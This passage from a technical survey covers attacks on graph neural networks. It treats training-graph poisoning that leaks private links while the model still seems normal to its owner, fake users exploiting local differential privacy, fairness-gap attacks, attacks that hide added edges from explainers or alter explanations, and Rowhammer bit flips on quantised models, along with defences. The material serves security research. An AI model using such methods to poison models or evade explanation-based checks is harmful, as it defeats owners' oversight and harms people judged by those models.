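The formal guarantee is weaker still, because every new noisy graph uses up more of the privacy budget. Ten added nodes at $\varepsilon = 7$ bring the total to at least 70, which makes the guarantee meaningless, and a payment network gains far more than ten accounts a day. An attacker who triggers many new versions of the graph could also average the outputs across versions to cancel some of the noise.

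### Poisoning a model so that it leaks more

An attacker can also poison the training graph so that the trained model's answers reveal more about which nodes are linked. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2023) do this in *VertexSerum*, raising the AUC of link stealing by 9.8% over the best earlier attack without reducing the model's accuracy. As with a backdoor, the model would therefore seem to its owner to work normally. Tian, Hu and Ye, in *CGP*, also study malicious users who poison a graph to expose other people's links.

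A graph's owner might use the same technique as a defense. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (2025) investigates whether fake nodes with trained features can confuse an attacker trying to steal links. The owner would be deliberately poisoning their own graph, and would have to show that the defense still works against an attacker who knows about the fake nodes.

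### From a stolen copy to an evasion attack

Model extraction gives an attacker a copy of the model on which to compute gradients, and link inference can reveal the graph structure that many evasion attacks need. Shen and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both mention this route, but its benefit to the attacker hasn't been measured. Fidelity figures don't show how many more predictions an attacker could flip with the copy than without it.

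Even a high-fidelity copy of a model may not reveal the attack that needs the fewest changes to the graph. In the watermark example, the copied fraud detector has weights (1, 0) instead of (1, 0.5) but agrees with the original on every ordinary account. On the copy, a fraudster with features (−1, 0) needs links to two honest accounts with features (1, 0) to pass as honest. On the original, one link to an account with features (0, 4) is enough. An attacker who searched for weaknesses on the copy would find the two-link attack, which also works on the original, but miss the one-link attack.

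Evidence is mixed on whether a closer copy of the target model makes a better surrogate. On the arXiv graph, an attack that used a GCN's own gradients did much better than one computed on a linear surrogate. A near-perfect copy might close much of that gap, though the two attacks also differed in their search methods. But in the experiments on fraud gangs, new nodes designed with an ordinary GCN did more damage to the detector CARE-GNN on YelpChi than nodes designed with CARE-GNN itself. A faithful copy can evidently be a worse surrogate than a different model that is easier to optimise against.

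A direct test would run the same attack with the same budget on a stolen copy of the victim model, on a surrogate trained without the victim's outputs, and on the victim itself. The difference in attack success between the first two would be the gain from extraction.

Inferred links should help most with indirect attacks, which require knowing much more of the graph than direct attacks do. Reconstructing the whole graph from posteriors is probably too inaccurate to help, because most of the guessed edges are wrong. NILS could recover the links in a small area much more accurately, but the attacker would already have created an account linked to the target and could use that account for the attack.

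### False reports under cover of noise

Under local differential privacy, users add noise to their data before sending it, so the server never sees the true values. *Devil's Hand* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how fake users can exploit this by linking themselves to real users and sending extreme values that still obey the output rules of the noise mechanism.

In a simple privacy mechanism, every user has a feature between −1 and 1 but reports only a plus or a minus. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a user with the value 1 reports a plus 73.1% of the time, and a user with the value −1 does so 26.9% of the time. Because any user might honestly send either sign, the server can't tell from a single report whether the user lied.

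The noise also magnifies the lie. To get the right average from such noisy reports, the server has to count each plus as

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

which is 2.16 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A fake user skips the random step and always sends a plus. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users are fake and the honest users' average is 0. If there were no noise and the fake users all claimed the highest value, they would raise the average to 0.05. With the noise, they raise it to about 0.11 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and to about 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, as if every user had the highest possible value.

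At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the server would have to count each plus as about 200. The harm to a trained model may grow more slowly than this weight, because the honest users' noise grows by the same factor and a model trained on such noisy values probably relies little on them.

The privacy noise does not fully hide fake users when each user reports many features. At $\varepsilon = 1$ for each feature, an honest user whose ten features all have the highest value would send ten pluses only about 4% of the time. A server could therefore flag users whose reports are too consistent. Fake users could respond by sending some minuses, but this would reduce their influence.

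### Can one defence serve both purposes?

Privacy noise can limit poisoning if the server adds it after collecting the data. Suppose a training procedure is differentially private for single edges with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and classifies an account as "honest" in 90% of its random runs. Changing one edge can raise the chance of another answer from 10% to at most 27%, a factor of $e$, so "honest" remains the most likely result. With two changed edges, the bound rises to 74%, so "honest" may no longer be the most likely result. At $\varepsilon = 7$, the factor for a single edge is about 1,100, which is too large to guarantee the result in this example.

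Fake users in a local scheme escape this limit because the guarantee covers only data that passes through the noise mechanism, and they choose the noisy report themselves. Zhang and colleagues warn that both central and local differential privacy are highly vulnerable to false data, but the central version does limit the effect of a few changes, though not of many, when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Certificates based on random noise are hard to combine with privacy because they use many noisy copies of the graph, and each copy adds to the total privacy loss. If each copy were private with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, summing the losses in the usual way would give a total $\varepsilon$ of 100 for 1,000 copies.

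Adversarial training could make privacy leakage worse. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible GNN on attacked graphs, and it seemed robust because it had memorised guessed labels. Membership attacks exploit this kind of memorisation. A model's owner could check for this by training the same inductive model with and without adversarial training, then running the same membership attack on both, retrained for each.

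Graph cleaning may help to protect links. A filter that removes edges between dissimilar nodes before training keeps those edges from influencing the model's predictions. These are the edges an attacker would find hardest to guess from features alone. An attacker could often guess the remaining edges anyway, because they join similar nodes. But if the owner filters only the training graph and makes predictions on the original one, the removed edges affect the predictions again, and an attacker can look for them with an attack such as LinkTeller.

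## Attacks on fairness, explanations and stored weights

Some kinds of damage may not show up in accuracy figures. An attacker can shift a model's mistakes from one group of people to another, or change the explanation given for a correct prediction. An attacker who can corrupt the memory of the computer running the model can also ruin the model after its owner has finished testing it.

### A gap between two groups

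Suppose a lender uses a GNN to approve loans for two groups, 0 and 1, of 100 people each, and 50 people in each group would repay. In each group, the model rejects five people who would repay and approves five who would not. It approves 50% of each group, and its accuracy is 90%. Now suppose its only mistakes are approving ten people in group 0 who would not repay and rejecting ten in group 1 who would. Accuracy is still 90%, but the model approves 60% of group 0 and only 40% of group 1.

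The statistical parity difference measures this gap:

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1),$$

where $\hat y = 1$ is the favourable prediction and $s$ is the person's group. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.2. A gap doesn't prove that the model is wrong. If more people in one group would repay, a model that never made a mistake would also have a gap.

Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, showed how an attacker can widen the gap by adding edges before training. In a homophilic graph, linking people of different classes makes the model more likely to misclassify them. The attacker therefore adds edges between people in group 1 who would repay and people in group 0 who would not. The model then tends to reject more of these people in group 1 and approve more of those in group 0, and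 both changes widen the gap.

One example of a fairness attack uses 28 basketball players and a model that predicts who earns a high salary. Before the attack, the model predicts a high salary for 7 of 12 American players and 10 of 16 foreign players, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. The attacker links highly paid foreign players to low-paid Americans. The retrained model predicts a high salary for 10 of the Americans and 7 of the foreign players, a gap of 39.6 points. It still predicts 17 high salaries in total.

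The attacker needs to know the graph, everyone's group and some of the labels, and guesses the other labels with a surrogate GCN. The attacker then adds edges at random within the chosen classes and groups. On a network of 67,435 users of Pokec, the Slovak social network, adding 10% more edges brought the gap between two regions to about 0.2, with no significant drop in accuracy. That is a large budget, about 62,000 false friendships. Creating a gap of similar size in the opposite direction took twice as many, so it is easier to harm a group that the model already disadvantages.

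By contrast, PR-BCD, the attack designed for large graphs, greatly reduced accuracy but hardly changed the gap. Testing a model against accuracy attacks therefore reveals little about its resistance to fairness attacks. The added links still widened the gap in two models designed to be fair, FairGNN and NIFTY, and when edges were randomly dropped during training.

### Choosing edges for their effect on fairness

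Sun and colleagues' general formula for tampering, in which the attacker maximises the model's loss, would need two changes to cover these attacks. The attacker has to maximise the gap, which depends on people's groups as well as the predictions, and has to keep the ordinary loss almost constant. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, make both changes in their attack, G-FairAttack:

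$$\max_{\hat A} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}}(\hat A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{L}(\hat A) - \mathcal{L}(A)| \le \epsilon,$$

with a separate limit on the number of changed edges. Like the general formula, this one covers both evasion and poisoning.

G-FairAttack tests possible edge changes on a surrogate GCN and rates each by how much it widens the gap between the two groups, minus a penalty for changing the ordinary loss. It makes the highest-rated change and repeats. For poisoning, it also retrains the surrogate after each change. Because the victim may be a model designed for fairness, the surrogate's training includes a penalty for giving the groups different score distributions.

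The table shows the gap in percentage points after poisoning a Facebook network of 1,045 users. The groups are defined by gender, and the attacker can change up to 5% of the edges. The adapted version of Metattack uses the meta-gradient of the gap. The second model is a GCN with a fairness penalty. FairGNN trains against a second network that is trained to predict a person's group, and EDITS adjusts the graph and features before training to make the groups more alike.

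| Victim | No attack | Random changes | Links as in Hussain and colleagues | Adapted Metattack | G-FairAttack | Accuracy, no attack → G-FairAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 33.3 | 15.0 | 80.3% → 78.6% |
| GCN with penalty | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 15.7 | 80.4% → 78.0% |
| FairGNN | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 80.4% → 77.9% |
| EDITS | 1.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 79.6% → 82.0% |

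The test set has only about 314 people, so the drops in accuracy amount to five to eight more mistakes, which an owner could easily overlook.

G-FairAttack did best against the three fair models, but the adapted Metattack was far stronger against an ordinary GCN. On Pokec, Metattack raised the GCN's gap from 8.4 to 44.9 points, while G-FairAttack reduced it to 6.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their surrogate model's fairness penalty, which an ordinary GCN lacks. The random links between groups also often narrowed the gap, perhaps because they favoured the already disadvantaged group.

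EDITS gave some protection. When the attacker changed the Pokec graph only after training, the gap for EDITS stayed at 1.9 points under three simpler attacks but rose to 4.3 under G-FairAttack. On Facebook, random changes after training raised the gap for EDITS from 0.3 to 4.7, nearly as high as the 5.6 under G-FairAttack. Some of G-FairAttack's apparent success against EDITS may therefore come from the model's sensitivity to any change. With any model, detecting a fairness attack requires measuring the gap regularly, which is difficult for a company that doesn't record its users' groups.

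### What an explainer returns

A GNN explainer identifies the edges or features that mattered most for a prediction. The widely used GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and runs the GNN on the weighted graph. It adjusts the weights to make the predicted class as probable as possible, then returns the edges with the largest weights. It can do the same for features.

In the earlier evasion example, an attacker flips the prediction for account $a$ to "minus" by adding an edge to an account with feature −2. An explainer that can return only one edge should return the added edge, since it caused the prediction. An investigator who doubts the prediction would then know to check that edge.

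### Hiding an attack from the explainer

Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, designed an attack that changes the prediction while keeping the new edges out of the explanation. These aims conflict, because an edge that changes a prediction is influential by definition. Their method, GEAttack, adds a second term to the attacker's loss:

$$\min_{\hat A} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\hat A, X)_v,\, y_t\big) + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{new}} M_{vj}.$$

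The first term is small when the model gives target $v$ the attacker's chosen class $y_t$. The second adds up the weights $M_{vj}$ that the explainer would give to the new edges, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of this second term. The attacker predicts these weights by simulating the explainer's gradient steps, then differentiates through those steps, much as Metattack differentiates through training. This requires full knowledge of both the GNN and the explainer. Sun and colleagues' formula would need the same extra term.

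GEAttack changed almost every target's prediction to the chosen class on three citation and publication graphs. Fan and colleagues measured how well it hid the added edges with a score that is higher when the explainer ranks those edges near the top. On the ACM graph, GEAttack scored 0.24 and Nettack scored 0.47. On Cora, the scores were 0.356 and 0.365, so GEAttack hid its edges almost no better than Nettack did.

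Randomly added edges scored 0.342 on Cora, and on Citeseer they scored slightly higher than Nettack's. GNNExplainer therefore ranked Nettack's edges about as highly as random ones. Each target received as many new edges as it already had, so a list of its important edges would probably include some new ones anyway. These results make GNNExplainer look less useful for finding attacks than Fan and colleagues' initial experiments suggested, even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it.

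### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Another attacker may leave the prediction unchanged and target its explanation. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a social network that correctly identifies a malicious user. If someone adds links between this user and ordinary users, the explainer may highlight those links, and moderators may wrongly suspect the ordinary users.

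Let $E(G)$ be the fixed number of edges that the explainer returns for graph $G$. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\hat G} \; |E(G) \setminus E(\hat G)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\hat G) = y,$$

which counts the original explanatory edges missing from the new explanation. Compared with Sun and colleagues' formula, a difference between explanations replaces the loss, and the prediction must stay correct. The attacker also may not delete the original explanatory edges, since that would make the task trivial, and must pass a strict version of Nettack's degree test.

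The stronger of two methods measures how much the explainer's loss changes when the original explanatory edges are removed. It then looks for changes to the graph that shrink this difference, so that the explainer is less likely to choose those edges. The attacker knows the explainer's loss and the edges it returned, but not its internal settings. Because the loss includes the GNN's output, the attacker also needs the GNN or a good substitute.

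The table shows how much of the explanation changed on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, when the attacker could change two edges. PGExplainer and GSAT are other explainers that weight edges.

| Explainer | Random changes | Attack with a substitute for the explainer's loss | Attack with the real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 42.5% | 64.8% |
| PGExplainer | 44.7% | 49.0% | 64.8% |
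| GSAT | 26.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% |

Random changes alone altered between a quarter and almost half of the explanation, so these explainers are unstable even without an attacker. The attack altered a good deal more when the attacker knew the loss, but for PGExplainer the increase was much smaller when the attacker didn't.

An attack can change an explanation without making it false. If someone links account $a$ to an account with feature 2, $a$'s score rises from 0.4 to 0.93 and the prediction stays "plus". The new edge is now the most influential one, so an explainer that returns it is right about the altered graph. Li and colleagues count this as a successful attack. Deleting the returned edges and measuring how much the prediction changes would help distinguish correct explanations of a misleading graph from failures of the explainer. Molecules pose a further problem because changing two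 bonds may produce a substance whose prediction has a different cause.

*GXAttack*, the method in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), attacks PGExplainer with full access while preserving the prediction. The altered graphs also change the explanations from GNNExplainer, GradCAM and SubgraphX, so switching to another explainer is unlikely to be enough to prevent the attack.

Li and colleagues tried to detect the altered graphs by comparing their structure with that of the originals, but every pair had a similarity above 0.95. An earlier method, from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021), uses decision rules that apply to many similar graphs to find edges whose removal would change the prediction. It makes explanations more robust to noise, which is a weaker requirement than resisting edges chosen by an attacker. Certificates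 for GNN predictions don't solve the problem either, because they guarantee the predicted class but not the edges given to explain it.

### Flipping bits in memory

A bit-flip attack changes a trained model's weights in memory without altering the graph. Attackers can do this with Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip until bits in nearby rows flip.

Many devices store weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save space and energy, a step called quantisation. This also limits the damage from a flipped bit, which can change an 8-bit number by at most 128 but can raise an ordinary 32-bit decimal number by up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2023) therefore studied the harder case of quantised models in *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips*.

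Their main target is the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up the neighbours' representations and passes the result through a small neural network. With suitable weights, a GIN can tell apart any two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test can. This test gives every node a colour, then repeatedly updates it based on the node's current colour and those of its neighbours. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, their structures differ.

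To match the test, each layer must give different outputs for different neighbourhoods. Suppose two nodes have neighbourhood sums of 2 and 3, and the layer multiplies each by a weight stored as 64, giving outputs of 128 and 192. In binary, 64 is 01000000, so flipping the single 1 turns the weight into 0. Both outputs become 0, and later layers can no longer distinguish the two neighbourhoods.

Kummer and colleagues look for the most damaging flips in three steps.

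1. Choose two batches of graphs, $X_a$ and $X_b$, for which the model's outputs differ as much as possible.
2. Use gradients to find promising bits, and test which flips bring the two sets of outputs closest together.
3. Make the best flips and repeat until the model's predictions are nearly random.

The search solves

$$\min_{\hat\theta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(X_a),\, f_{\hat\theta}(X_b)\big),$$

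where $\hat\theta$ is the altered set of weights. It needs no labels. Sun and colleagues' formula searches over altered graphs, so it would have to search over altered weights instead and count flipped bits in the budget.

On six molecular datasets and two social ones, a new method needed fewer than 33 bit flips on average to make five-layer GINs give almost random answers. Random flips did little. An older method, designed for image classifiers, chooses the flips that most increase the classification loss. In a preliminary test, it needed 953 flips to fully degrade the model on one molecular dataset, and 2,662 were not enough on another. The new method had a smaller advantage on the social networks, where the classes depend less on the exact structure, and on one of them the two methods did equal damage.

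The number of flips matters because earlier hardware research suggests that an attacker can make only about 24 to 50 precise flips in several hours. Someone who could overwrite the model file directly wouldn't face this limit. The attack requires much more access than an account or the ability to query the model. The attacker has to flip exact bits on the machine that runs the model, and needs the weights and some suitable graphs to choose them. Kummer and colleagues call this grey-box access, although the search uses the whole model. They note that an attacker might get the weights from a publicly released model or an identical device.

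Later work includes *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which examines how a GNN's ability to distinguish structures affects its resistance to bit flips, and *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (2025), which searches for vulnerable bits within individual layers because the effect of a fault can depend on the layer. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) proposes a defence that changes how the model combines node representations into one vector for the whole graph, and tests it against Kummer and colleagues' attack on an unquantised GIN.

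*Crossfire* (2025) is a defence against bit-flip attacks designed specifically for GNNs. It follows earlier systems such as RADAR, which uses hashes (short fingerprints of the stored weights) to detect changes while the model runs, and NeuroPots, which plants decoy neurons to attract an attacker's flips. Graph filters and certificates against changed edges don't help against bit flips, because they rely on the weights being intact. An owner who detects a change can reload the weights from a protected copy, but an attacker who still has access to the memory could flip the same bits again.
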